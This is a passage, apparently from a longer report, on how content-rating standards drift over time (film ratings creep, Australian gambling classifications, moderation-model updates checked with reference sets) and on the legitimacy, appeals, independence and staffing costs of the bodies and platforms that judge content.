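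Anyone making such a count would need to allow for changes in the labels. The explanatory statement in the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) introduced the advice "Chance-based in-game purchases", and the Classification Board has since simplified its advice terms for themes. A researcher who searched for the same words before and after these changes might think the standard had changed when only the label had.

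The tool's algorithm gives the same rating to the same answers until someone edits it. Drift would have to come in through the developers who answer the questionnaire. According to Australian Classification's *Game guidelines for gambling-like content FAQ*, a game contains simulated gambling if it meets five conditions:

- the player interacts with it;
- the setting resembles or works like a real, age-restricted gambling service;
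- taking part requires a stake of value;
- the outcome is random;
- the player can lose the stake.

A game that does not meet the threshold can carry the milder advice "gambling themes" at any rating from G upwards. Developers therefore have a reason to read "resembles" narrowly, and they may read it more narrowly once they learn the consequences of answering yes.

A year after the rules began, Marcus Carter and other researchers looked at the labels on popular games. The University of Sydney's *Kids exposed* (2025) reports that 20% of the top 100 games on Apple's App Store had the wrong rating, compared with 48% on Google Play. The difference between the stores isn't drift, because the same rule applied to both at the same time. Some old labels may be lawful, because a game classified before 22 September 2024 keeps its rating unless someone revokes the rating or modifies the game, according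 to Australian Classification's *Game guidelines for gambling-like content fact sheet*. But if many new games are also rated too low, the 7,501 adult ratings understate how many the rules require.

### Ratings creep in American films

The best-known suspected case of drift is *ratings creep*, the claim that American films with a given rating contain more violence, sex or swearing than they used to. Thompson and Yokota tested this claim in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), using films released from 1992 to 2003. They combined official ratings and rating reasons with descriptions of each film's content from two independent review services, Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind.

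The Harvard School of Public Health study covered 1,906 films, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. It found that sex had increased in PG, PG-13 and R films, violence in PG and PG-13 films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that the findings demonstrated ratings creep.

The result depends on whether the review services kept their standards steady over the decade. If their reviewers became more sensitive, films would seem to get worse even if they hadn't changed. If the reviewers became less sensitive, the real increase was larger than the measured one.

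The average score within a rating is also a poor guide to where raters draw the line between ratings. Suppose three PG-13 films score 3, 4 and 5 for violence, and four R films score 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the raters start giving a PG-13 to the film that scores 6, the PG-13 average rises from 4 to 4.5 and the R average from 7.5 to 8. Both categories look more violent although no film has changed. The PG-13 average can also rise when the raters leave the line where it was, if studios make more films that score 5.

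*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* came closer to measuring the threshold between ratings. Its researchers coded how explicit the violence and sex were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, then looked at the ratings issued since 1968. Violent films that would once have been rated R increasingly got a PG-13, and the remaining R films became more violent, much as in the example. The researchers found no such shift for sex.

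Part of the movement may reflect a deliberate change, since the industry introduced PG-13 in 1984 and a new category between PG and R could draw films from both. But that would explain a single shift better than a continuing one. The contrast with sex is more informative, because if years of viewing had simply numbed the raters, their standard for sex would probably have moved too.

Perez's undergraduate thesis, *A Content Analysis of the MPAA*, found slight increases in a few categories but no hard evidence of ratings creep over 40 years. This is weak counter-evidence, but it suggests that findings of creep may depend on how researchers choose and score films.

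Single films are even weaker evidence of drift. Journalists pointed to *The Santa Clause*, a 1994 comedy rated PG, whose 2002 sequel was rated G. The National Catholic Register's *"Ratings Creep"* objected that the original had risqué jokes and a story about divorce, while the sequel's dialogue was tamer. Thompson had been concerned about the violence. Someone who gives more weight to divorce than to slapstick violence could reasonably think the raters got both films right.

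Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system in 1968, raised a broader objection, telling The Harvard Crimson that the study was "deeply flawed" because it assumed that every decade had the same standards. This is a serious point about a system in which parents rate films for other parents. Some evidence also suggests that parents judge violence by its context. According to research summarised in *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas*, parents accept gun violence in films for viewers over 14 if it seems justified and the film leaves out its upsetting effects.

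That research fits a system that is more lenient about violence than about sex, but it doesn't show that parents changed. Supporting Valenti's argument would require parents' answers to the same questions in 1992 and 2003. Even then, parents and raters might have influenced each other. Parents who see more violence in PG-13 films may come to regard it as normal, and raters can then say they are following parents. Whether parents or raters changed the standard, a mother who relies on her memory of the PG-13 films of her youth will misjudge today's.

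A better experiment would have one group of people judge old and new material together. *Have LEGO Products Become More Violent?* took this approach with toy catalogues. Participants perceived the violence as moderate or brutal in an estimated 20% of cases for 1980 and 58% for 2015. Because people judged both periods in one survey, a gradual change in the judges' standards can't explain the difference. A film board could do the same by mixing lesser-known films from different years and hiding their original ratings, although clothes and picture quality would reveal some dates.

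### How boards hold a standard steady or move it openly

Most of the ways film boards limit drift work better against one person's lapses than against a shift that everyone shares. If one of the BBFC's two examiners for a film has become careless, the other may notice. But if both have grown used to on-screen stabbings, they will agree as often as ever, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the standard has stayed the same over five years.

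Written records help people compare decisions from different years. Members of Australia's Classification Board take notes on blue paper, known as *Blues*, on the strongest elements they see, and the Board describes some of its decisions in its annual reports. In *The Garfield Movie*, a bull punches the cat through the air into a tree, knocking out several teeth, but the cat is fine in the next shot. The Board rated the film G because the violence was slapstick and the tone light-hearted. An example like this clarifies "very mild" better than a definition could, and people can later check whether a similar punch still gets a G.

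Comparing a new case only with the most recent one is risky because small changes can add up. Under Australia's older assessor schemes, the Board checked recommendations that were inconsistent with earlier episodes or seasons of the same series. Suppose each season of a crime series is 5% more violent than the last. Each increase is small, but the tenth season is 55% more violent than the first. Reviewers therefore need to compare the tenth season with the first as well as the ninth.

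Before Australia opened classification to accredited outsiders in 2024, the Board reviewed its standards and tested the online training package. That financial year, 80 people gained accreditation. Training everyone from the same material reduces random disagreement, but if the trainers' interpretation of the standards has shifted, all 80 may learn the shifted version.

Fixed terms keep any member from growing numb over two or three decades. Members of Australia's Classification Board serve up to five years at a time and seven in total. New members bring a fresh eye but may know little about how the board used to apply a phrase. According to the board's 2024–25 report, the terms of all five current members, excluding temporary ones, were due to end on 31 December 2026. Reappointments can preserve some continuity, and staggered terms would prevent all the members from leaving at once.

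A board can change its standard openly by consulting the public and publishing new guidelines, as the BBFC does every few years, most recently in 2024. The Australian government is only now carrying out the first full update of its classification guidelines since 1995, although it revised individual guidelines in between. When standards go that long without a full review, board members either apply a view the public may no longer hold or adjust the standard themselves without saying so.

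For Mettlesome and the Social Research Centre's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2026), researchers surveyed about 300 people and ran a three-day online discussion with 38. They held workshops with 40 people in Brisbane and Sydney and interviewed 38 expert groups. They turned the results into 22 proposals, which they tested in a survey of 1,000 adults, parents and children.

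Workshops can show why people object to a scene, but measuring a change in public opinion takes large surveys that ask the same question each time. If the samples are random, two surveys of 12,000 people, the number in the BBFC's last one, can detect a shift of about 1.3 percentage points or more. With 1,000 people in each survey, the shift would have to be about 4.4 points, and a shift among parents alone would have to be larger still because they are only part of each sample.

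Several of the 22 proposals relate to drift. The researchers thought that ambiguous guidelines left room for broad interpretation and bias, and the Classification Board supports clearer definitions. Companies also worried that ratings depended on which members sat on the panel. The researchers recorded this concern but didn't say whether it was true. The Board could find out by giving the same 100 titles to two panels that don't confer. Another proposal would keep a title's earlier rating on record when the rating changes, which would make later studies of drift much easier.

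The Board considers the current standards broadly fit for purpose and opposes raising the MA 15+ category to MA 16+. It argues that the change would require new thresholds for M, MA 15+ and R 18+, and could weaken protection at the first two. If the legal limit starts at 16, material that suits 15-year-olds but not younger children could be rated M, which is only advisory. The Board also opposes a new PG-13 rating unless the public and industry overwhelmingly want one. Changing one category can shift the thresholds of neighbouring categories, and anyone comparing ratings from before and after such a change would have to allow for this.

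The researchers also proposed a permanent advisory council of community members. The Board doubts that such a council could be representative and prefers to consult the public at regular intervals. Regular consultation is probably the better guard against drift, provided the Board asks the same questions each time, because council members who spend years discussing difficult content could grow used to it, just as examiners do.

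Rules can be changed openly without a full review every time. The government consulted the public, the industry and the states before it adopted the gambling rules, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *New mandatory minimum classifications gambling games content*. Parents can find out what changed and when, even if they dislike the result.

### How models change

Software's decisions can vary even though it doesn't get bored or used to violence. A language model may judge the same post differently from one run to the next because it usually picks words at random, weighted by probability. Suppose it has a 60% chance of removing a borderline post. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the chance is 99%, they will disagree only about 2% of the time. These disagreements are random and can occur within the same minute.

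Asking the model several times and taking the majority helps less than one might expect. With five runs on the borderline post, the majority favours removal 68% of the time, so two such votes still disagree about 43% of the time. Operators can also make answers steadier by setting the model to choose the most likely word at each step, though small differences in how the hardware calculates can still change a close answer. A steady answer can still be wrong, and a post this close to the line may be better decided by a person.

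Real drift can occur when a platform sends its rules to another company's model and that company replaces the model with a new version. The new version may apply "graphic" or "threat" more broadly, even though the rule and the post are the same. Using a fixed version prevents this until the company retires it. The New Braunfels librarian thought the book-screening software flagged more each time staff ran it. The cause may have been an update, a changed setting or random variation. Staff could have helped separate these causes by running the software on a saved list of books several times in one day and again a month later.

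An edit to a model's instructions deliberately changes the rule for certain posts, but it causes drift if it also changes how the model applies rules nobody meant to change. Investigators can use a log of edits to find a starting date, but they have to check well beyond the posts that prompted the edit.

Retraining on past human decisions can preserve old drift or create more. A model trained on American film ratings from 1992 to 2003 would learn whatever drift those ratings contain. A model that learns from corrections to its own decisions can also drift if people check only the posts it restricts. Suppose it restricts 10% of posts, and reviewers always release the mildest one in twenty of these because it looks harmless next to the rest. The next version restricts 9.5%, and the reviewers again release the mildest twentieth. After ten rounds, the model restricts only about 6% of posts, although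 nobody decided to relax the rule. Reviewers also need to see some of the posts that the model left up.

Drift can occur in describing the content or in rating it. In a system like CLEARD, where a person describes the content and software rates the description, the software's rules stay fixed until someone edits them, but the person may start to call a fight "moderate" that they would once have called "strong". Where a model writes the description and a person decides the rating, a model update can shift the ratings even if the person applies the same standard. An institution that stores both the description and the decision can tell which one changed.

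### Judging 500 old cases again

A platform can test each update by having the model rejudge a *reference set*, a fixed collection of content. Suppose the set has 500 items. After an update, the model makes a stricter decision on 30, a more lenient one on 12, and the same one on the other 458.

If the update had no overall direction, each of the 42 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, and one would expect about 21 in each group. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two decisions on the same items, measures how far the result is from an even split:

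(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7.

A value as high as 7.7 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the update has very probably made the model stricter. The net increase is 18 restrictions out of 500 items, or 3.6%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the set resembles the platform's ordinary traffic, the update would add roughly 36,000 restrictions per million decisions.

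A fair comparison needs posts the platform left up as well as posts it removed. If the set held only removed posts, every changed decision would be more lenient. The platform should also run the old version again instead of relying on its recorded answers. Running it twice also shows how much its decisions vary between runs. If two runs differ on 40 of the 500 items, 42 changes after an update are not unusual, although the 30–12 split still is.

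If an update makes decisions stricter on 21 items and more lenient on 21 others, the statistic is zero, even though 42 people would get a different decision. The model might have become harsher on war reporting and softer on threats, for example. The platform should therefore look at each policy area separately and have people read the changed items. With twenty policy areas, at least one will probably show a significant change at the 5% level by chance, so the platform should retest any surprising result on new items.

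Small changes are easy to miss. A split of 13 to 8 gives a statistic of 1.2, which could easily be chance, but a net change of 1% means 10,000 decisions in every million. With ten times as many items and the same proportions, a split of 130 to 80 gives 11.9, which is very unlikely to be chance. A large platform can easily afford to run 5,000 items through a model. Having people judge them costs more, but they need to read only the items whose decisions changed.

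The test also doesn't show which version is right. The 30 stricter decisions may correct mistakes that the old model made for months. To find out, reviewers have to judge the changed items without knowing which version made which decision. If they agree with the new version, the platform should keep it and reconsider similar posts that the old one left up.

A fixed set of test items gradually stops resembling what people post. A set from 2022 would contain few realistic AI-generated videos, so a model could judge every old item as it did before and still misjudge a new kind of fake. Replacing the whole set each year would solve this, but the results could no longer be compared with those from earlier years. A platform can instead keep a permanent core of items, add a supplement each year, and report the supplement's results separately.

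Developers can also tune a model to the reference set, perhaps unintentionally. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the model judges all 500 items correctly, it may improve on those items but not on others. The platform should use one set for development and keep another hidden from the developers and the supplier. It should replace any hidden items that leak, because a model may have been trained on them.

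The approved answers also become outdated. Suppose a panel decided in 2020 that a certain insult was mild, but the public now considers it serious. A model that still agrees with the panel has not drifted, but it may no longer follow a rule based on public standards. The platform should keep the 2020 answer with its date and add a new one from a current panel. It can then check for drift by comparing the model with the old answers, and for changes in public standards by comparing the two panels.

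## Legitimacy: why people accept or reject the decision-maker

In disputes over content judgments, *legitimacy* can mean either the decision-maker's right to decide or the public's belief that it has that right. Researchers call the second *perceived legitimacy* and measure it with surveys. Both are different from accuracy. Even if a model agrees with every answer in a reference set, users can still deny that its owner should be judging their posts at all.

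The two review panels in the *Gender Queer* dispute gave the book the same rating, the first unlawfully and the second lawfully. That legal difference doesn't affect whether the rating was correct, and people who objected to the book may reject both decisions. The public can also believe that a decision-maker has legal power it lacks. British parents, for example, may assume that the advisory age ratings on streaming services are legally binding.

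Institutions that judge content base their claim to decide on several things, each with a weak point.

| Basis of the claim | Who relies on it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Australia's Classification Board | A valid law can contain a bad rule |
| Expertise | Librarians and film examiners | Knowing a book well doesn't settle a moral disagreement about it |
| Representation | Elected school boards; American film raters, as parents | A majority may neglect what a minority wants to read |
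| Fair procedure | Courts and review boards | A careful hearing can still apply a bad rule |
| Independence | Tribunals and Meta's Oversight Board | An independent body can be wrong and hard to remove |
| Good results | Platforms that quote accuracy figures | Someone has to decide which results are good |

Most institutions combine several of these. A platform's legal claim comes mostly from the terms its users accepted, which is a weak basis when a shopkeeper can't leave because all her customers are on that service.

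### Tyler's argument that fair procedure wins over the losers

Every institution that judges content makes decisions that somebody dislikes. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people accept such decisions mainly because the procedure was fair. Meares and Tyler (2014), in *The Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, call fair procedure the primary factor in whether people feel they should accept a decision, whether from the U.S. Supreme Court or a local court.

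In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler divides procedural fairness into two parts. Fair decision-making means people can tell their side (*voice*) and the authority is neutral. Fair treatment means the authority is respectful and seems trustworthy. On this view, a hearing shows the person that the authority takes her seriously as a member of the community. She then sees the authority as legitimate, feels some obligation to obey it, and is more willing to accept its next decision too, even if she loses again.

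*What Is Procedural Justice?* discusses an older list of criteria that includes *correctability*, meaning opportunities, such as appeals, to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions. The list also includes the quality of the decisions, so people who rate a procedure may already be considering its accuracy.

The argument rests on assumptions that are more likely to hold in a courtroom than on a platform. People have to know what the procedure was, but someone whose appeal fails within seconds can hardly tell whether anyone read it. They also have to feel they were treated with respect. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* finds that whether people think judges are trustworthy and care about the public has the strongest effect, ahead of voice and neutrality. A form letter from an automated system gives little sign of trustworthiness or care. In design workshops reported in *Contestability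 For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), people from communities that had had trouble with moderation proposed, among other things, that platforms treat users with more compassion.

The most doubtful premise is that people judge the procedure separately from the result. If losing makes a procedure look unfair, a survey will find a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance even if changing the procedure would do little to increase acceptance. Suppose a better procedure raises people's fairness rating by 1 point, and winning raises it by 2. Each point of perceived fairness adds half a point to their acceptance of the decision, and winning adds another full point directly. The better procedure then adds 0.5 points of acceptance, while winning adds 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 points. Perceived fairness does increase acceptance in this example, but improving the procedure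 adds only a quarter as much as giving people the result they wanted.

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning procedures and results at random.

### Who should decide? Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested four kinds of decision-maker on 93 American Facebook users. The researchers chose nine posts that people strongly disagreed about and that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. Each participant saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The researchers randomly assigned whether each post was removed or left up, and participants learned only afterwards that the decisions were not real.

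Participants then answered five questions about each decision-maker, such as whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Their one-point lead over contractors could have been chance. The researchers had expected juries to score highest because juries represent the community, but 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

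Agreement with the outcome mattered more. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who strongly agreed with the decision than among those who strongly disagreed, four times the gap between experts and algorithms. This comparison slightly understates the effect of procedure, because it sets the whole range of opinion against a change in one brief description. One step up the five-level agreement scale added about 1.9 points, roughly as much as replacing the algorithm with experts. The posts were also unusually divisive, so opinions about the outcome could affect the score more than they would with ordinary spam.

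If Tyler is right that fair procedures help people accept decisions they dislike, a respected decision-maker should narrow the gap between people who like the result and people who don't. Pan and colleagues found no significant narrowing for any of the four decision-makers. But with only 93 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. For experts, the estimates do not rule out a narrowing of about 1.4 points in the 7.4-point gap. The participants also had nothing at stake, because none of the posts was theirs.

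The written answers suggest that impartiality isn't enough to earn trust. About half the participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, yet 34% named it the least trustworthy, almost as many as named the contractor. Many thought it couldn't understand context or performed badly. Some who trusted it added conditions, such as a right to appeal to a human.

### Does an appeal make people think a decision is fairer?

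*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal after an unfavourable moderation decision. Participants rated the fairness, accountability and trustworthiness of the automated decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings. Many participants who wrote appeals objected not only to the decision but also to automation, the system's inconsistency, or the moderation of such content at all, which someone reviewing a single post cannot address.

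Real users also seem unhappy with automated appeals. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) examined the experience of people who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. These users found the automated appeals opaque and unjust. People with bad experiences are the most likely to take part in such research, so the study can't show what the average user thinks, but its findings fit the earlier experiment.

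A much larger experiment found stronger support for appeals. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. They randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. The table shows the average effect of each change on the chance that people would choose a system.

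| Change to the hiring system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
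| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

The experiment also tested why people want an appeal. If they want it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes. An appeal that rescues half of those wrongly rejected would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10%, and 15 in every 100 at 30%. Yet its value to the job seekers stayed the same, to within 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect. They also offer other explanations: people may doubt that an appeal works in a system that makes so many mistakes, or they may assume that a company offering one is better than they would expect from its error rate.

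These results don't necessarily contradict those from the Facebook experiment. The job seekers were choosing a system before it had judged them, and appealing took them no time or effort in the experiment. The people in the Facebook experiment had already received a bad decision. Someone may sensibly want a right of appeal beforehand and still find little comfort in it after a decision goes against them. Hiring also differs because nearly everyone accepts that an employer may choose its staff, while many users dispute that a platform should police opinions.

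Other evidence on human involvement is mixed. Wang and colleagues discuss two lending studies. In the first, an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), adding a human supervisor did not make people think the process was fairer. People may respond differently to a human who has the final word than to one who only watches the system. The second study found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

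The experiments support a more limited version of Tyler's argument. People want fair procedures and prefer some decision-makers to others, but in a single dispute the result usually matters more. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two survey experiments with the general public, also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. The relative importance of outcome and procedure depends on how strongly people feel about the outcome and how much the procedures differ.

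Procedure may affect acceptance more over many years than it does in one experiment. The political scientist James Gibson distinguishes support for a particular decision from *diffuse support*, the goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, the losing side complied quickly and the Court's standing suffered no measurable damage. The Court built that goodwill over generations, so a platform that introduces an expert panel this year can't expect the same.

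### Independence and who pays for it

Participants in the Facebook study rarely gave independence as a reason for trusting anyone. Only 8% of those who considered the expert panel the most impartial mentioned it. But independence also affects what a body decides, whether or not the public notices. A board that depends on the companies it judges may go easy on them, and a board that depends on ministers may ban material that embarrasses them.

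The American film rating body has the most obvious conflict of interest. The trade associations of the studios and the cinemas run it, and producers' fees pay for it. It keeps most raters' names secret, saying that this protects them from pressure. Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify them for his documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006). He reported that some had no children under 18, although the body presents its raters as parents of children. He also criticised the appeals process because film-makers could not cite the board's ratings of similar films. The body rated the documentary NC-17, and Dick lost his appeal.

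The Motion Picture Association announced reforms in 2007, including letting film-makers refer to other films on appeal. Keeping raters anonymous is partly defensible, because a studio that knew a rater's name could lobby her or offer her work. But the public then has to take the association's word for who the raters are. An outside auditor could check that they have children of the right age without publishing their names.

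The BBFC is also funded by fees from the companies whose work it rates. British law reduces this conflict of interest for films on disc. The government must approve the scale of fees, and a distributor can't take a film to a more lenient rival because the law recognises only one body. For streaming, the board had agreements with 27 licensees in 2025, all voluntary, so a service that finds the ratings too strict can threaten to leave. There is no evidence that this has influenced a rating, but the board has a stronger incentive to be lenient with streaming than with discs.

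Public surveys are partial evidence against the charge that the board serves its customers. In research the BBFC published for 2025, 96% of parents found its ratings on Netflix helpful, and 77% said they had more confidence in those ratings because they were based on the board's standards. Netflix produces these ratings itself, so it relies on the public's trust in the BBFC, which is reasonable as long as the board actually checks the results. But the figures measure what parents believe, and a parent who finds a rating helpful usually has no way of knowing whether the film should have had a different one.

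Survey wording also matters. The board reports that 88% of people see a real child protection risk if anime is *not* rated appropriately and consistently. Few people seem likely to disagree with that, so the result is weak evidence of how well the board rates anime.

Meta is the only funder of its Oversight Board. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take money back from the trust after a ruling it dislikes, but it decides whether to add more when the money runs low, and the board's members know that. The board describes itself as an independent body of 21 human rights experts, and it has often ruled against Meta.

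A board with guaranteed funding and a narrow remit can be independent, but only on a small number of questions. Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the Board's broader recommendations. Meta also controls which kinds of dispute the Board can hear, which is why the owner of a closed account still cannot bring a case. The Board credits itself with getting Meta to reform its strike system and explain more removals to users, but it has asked for more openness about the most severe strikes than Meta has provided.

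### India: when the government can overrule the tribunal

India's government appoints the members of the country's film board, and for many years film-makers could appeal the board's decisions only to the government. The writer and director K. A. Abbas challenged this system after a dispute over a documentary. In *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld censorship before release, but the government's lawyer accepted that appeals should go to a court or an independent tribunal. Parliament later created the Film Certification Appellate Tribunal, which began work in the 1980s. Its chair was a retired judge or someone qualified to be a judge.

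The law still let the government reopen a film's case after the tribunal had decided it and make any order it thought fit. In *Union of India v. K. M. Shankarappa* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the tribunal performed a judicial function, so its decision bound the government. India's constitution requires the executive to obey judicial decisions, and a power to revise them would instead make those decisions subject to the executive. Parliament could change the law, but ministers could not replace a ruling they disliked.

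The government had defended the power partly by citing the risk of public disorder. The Court answered that an expert body had already considered the film's effect on the public, and that keeping order was the government's own job. This limit matters because without it, anyone who threatened to riot could get a certified film banned.

Although the ruling protected the tribunal's decisions, the government abolished the tribunal itself by ordinance in April 2021, as part of a wider cut in the number of tribunals. Parliament confirmed the change that August. Film-makers now have to appeal to a High Court. This made appeals more independent in one respect, because High Court judges have much greater job security than government-appointed tribunal members. But a specialist tribunal is usually cheaper and simpler to use than a court with a long backlog.

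A High Court can rule quickly when necessary. In June 2016 the Bombay High Court cleared *Udta Punjab*, a film about drug abuse, four days before its planned release, reducing the board's 13 demands for changes to one cut and a revised disclaimer. But the film was a major production with well-known stars and good lawyers. The director of a small documentary is more likely to accept the cuts, like the cinema owners who seldom fought Maryland's censors.

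Weeks after abolishing the tribunal, the government published a draft law that would have let it send certified films back to the board for re-examination. Film-makers protested, and the law that Parliament passed in 2023 instead removed the old power of revision. An institution's independence therefore depends on whether ministers can close it, leave its seats empty or send cases elsewhere, as well as on whether they can overturn its decisions.

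### Librarians, elected boards and parents

In library disputes, each side can usually claim some kind of legitimacy. Librarians have training, know the collection and apply a written policy. But no one elected them, and whether a frank novel belongs in a school is partly a moral question, on which a degree in librarianship gives no special authority. An elected board answers to the people who pay for the library and can vote its members out. But voters chose those members for their views on taxes, buildings and much else, so the election result is poor evidence of what the community thinks about *Beloved*.

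Leaving the decision to elected representatives doesn't show which rule is better either. Legislators in New Jersey and Texas both had democratic authority, but they adopted opposite rules on whether a challenged book stays on the shelf during review.

A parent has the strongest claim over what her own child reads. Her claim is much weaker when she asks the school to remove a book, because she is then also deciding for children whose parents want it available. A school can meet the stronger claim by blocking a title on one pupil's library card. Some parents will object that their child can still read a friend's copy at lunch. Removing the book from the library wouldn't always prevent that either, because the friend could have bought it in a shop.

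These claims are easier to reconcile if they apply to different steps. An elected board is well placed to adopt the selection policy in public, before anyone knows which books it will affect. Librarians are better placed to apply it to a particular book, and parents can restrict what their own children read. If the board hears the final appeal, it should have to explain its decision under the policy it adopted. When the Island Trees board rejected its committee's advice without giving reasons, nobody could tell whether it had applied a standard or simply disliked the books.

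This division of labour won't satisfy someone who thinks the policy itself is immoral. A school's policy may also be so vague that a librarian has to make the moral choice again when applying it. In that case the board should rewrite the policy rather than leave the librarian to take the blame.

### Can an appeal make an unfair system look fair?

If people value a procedure for its own sake, an institution can gain their approval without correcting any mistakes. It could add an appeal button, reject nearly every appeal and point to the button whenever someone complains. Users might then spend their effort on appeals that will almost certainly fail instead of suing or campaigning for a better rule.

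Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) produced this effect in the laboratory with 179 students, who worked towards a target that the experimenters set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters announced the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

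In the hiring experiment, people liked a system in which AI screens applications and a human chooses among those that pass almost as much as one in which a human makes every decision. With AI screening, nobody sees the applications that the software rejects, so the human can't reconsider a good candidate who was wrongly screened out. Yet the preference for the all-human system didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. A company could win most of the approval that comes with a human decision while still letting software reject applicants without human review.

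Evidence from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok suggests that an appeals process is less effective at winning over people who have lost something. Appeals did not improve their opinion of the decision, and many of them saw the process as a sham. The people most likely to be misled are those who have never used the process, such as prospective customers, journalists and legislators, who could otherwise press for a better one.

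The best argument for even a weak appeal is that it creates evidence that would not otherwise exist. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, proposes comparing the number of reversals with the platform's own accuracy target, since the number of wrongful removals must be at least that high.

Suppose a platform says that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. The target allows 30,000 mistakes, so the platform has missed it, and nobody needs to review a random sample to prove this. The company might reply that some reversals were goodwill gestures or relied on new documents, but at least 17,000 of them, about 36%, would have to be of that kind for the platform to have met its target.

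The check can show that a platform missed its target but not that it met it, because a platform with only 10,000 reversals might still have missed. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a measure of accuracy but not to declare a target in advance. Without a declared target, the number of reversals can't show that a platform fell short of it.

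Reversal rates also cannot show that a rule is unfair if reviewers apply it correctly. If a platform bans all criticism of the police, an honest reviewer will uphold the removal of every cartoon about police violence, and the reversal rate will be zero. The evidence of unfairness is then in what people write in their appeals. A thousand appeals calling the rule unjust are a good reason to review it, but they can prompt a review only if the appeal form has space for text and someone with power over the rule reads it.

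Evidence also has to reach someone who will act on it. Many appeals over the Colombian police cartoon succeeded, but Meta did not remove it from its matching bank until an outside board took up the case. A weak appeals process is worth having if the company must publish the outcomes and let an independent body examine the files. If the company keeps both private, critics are right to suspect that the process exists mainly for show.

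A company can find out whether its appeals correct mistakes or only win users' approval by measuring the two separately. It could offer a new form of appeal to a random half of its users, ask both halves how fair they think the system is, and have independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from each. If the new form raises the fairness ratings but leaves just as many mistakes in place, it has improved only the company's reputation.

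## Whether review can keep up with automated volume

An appeal can correct a mistake only if someone competent considers it. Platforms often object that they make far too many decisions for people to check. No company could hire enough staff to read everything its users post, but large companies could afford to have people review every appeal, and probably every decision that threatens an irreversible loss.

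### How many reviewers it would take

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content every three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the total were only 200 billion, spending ten seconds on each piece would take about 1.3 million reviewers working 33 hours a week.

Platforms restrict only a small part of this content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social platforms sent to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. This total only approximates the number of decisions the platforms made in those months, because TikTok sent nothing on 36 days and X typically reported its decisions about a month late.

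Users contest far fewer decisions than that. By Maynard's count, platforms that disclosed their results decided 45,325,694 complaints in the same half-year. At two minutes each, those complaints would take about 1.5 million hours to review. A reviewer who averages 33 hours a week works about 850 hours in half a year, so reviewing them all would take about 1,800 people.

| What people review in half a year | Cases | Reviewers at 2 minutes each | Reviewers at 10 minutes each |
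|---|---|---|---|
| Every restriction by the eight platforms | 630 million | 24,700 | 123,600 |
| Every complaint in Maynard's total | 45.3 million | 1,800 | 8,900 |
| Irreversible restrictions, if they are 1% of the total | 6.3 million | 250 | 1,240 |

The 1% in the last row is an assumption, since platforms don't publish how many of their decisions are irreversible. Platforms can also reduce that share. For example, a company that keeps a closed account's data for a year has that long to review the case before erasing anything.

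If a reviewer costs €50,000 a year, the 8,900 people in the table would cost the companies a total of about €220 million per half-year. Facebook and Instagram, with about a third of the complaints, would pay about €75 million of that. Their owner reported revenue of $201 billion last year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). Complaints from the rest of the world would add to the cost, but when a company says it can't review appeals by hand, it usually means it would rather spend the money on something else.

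### What the averages leave out

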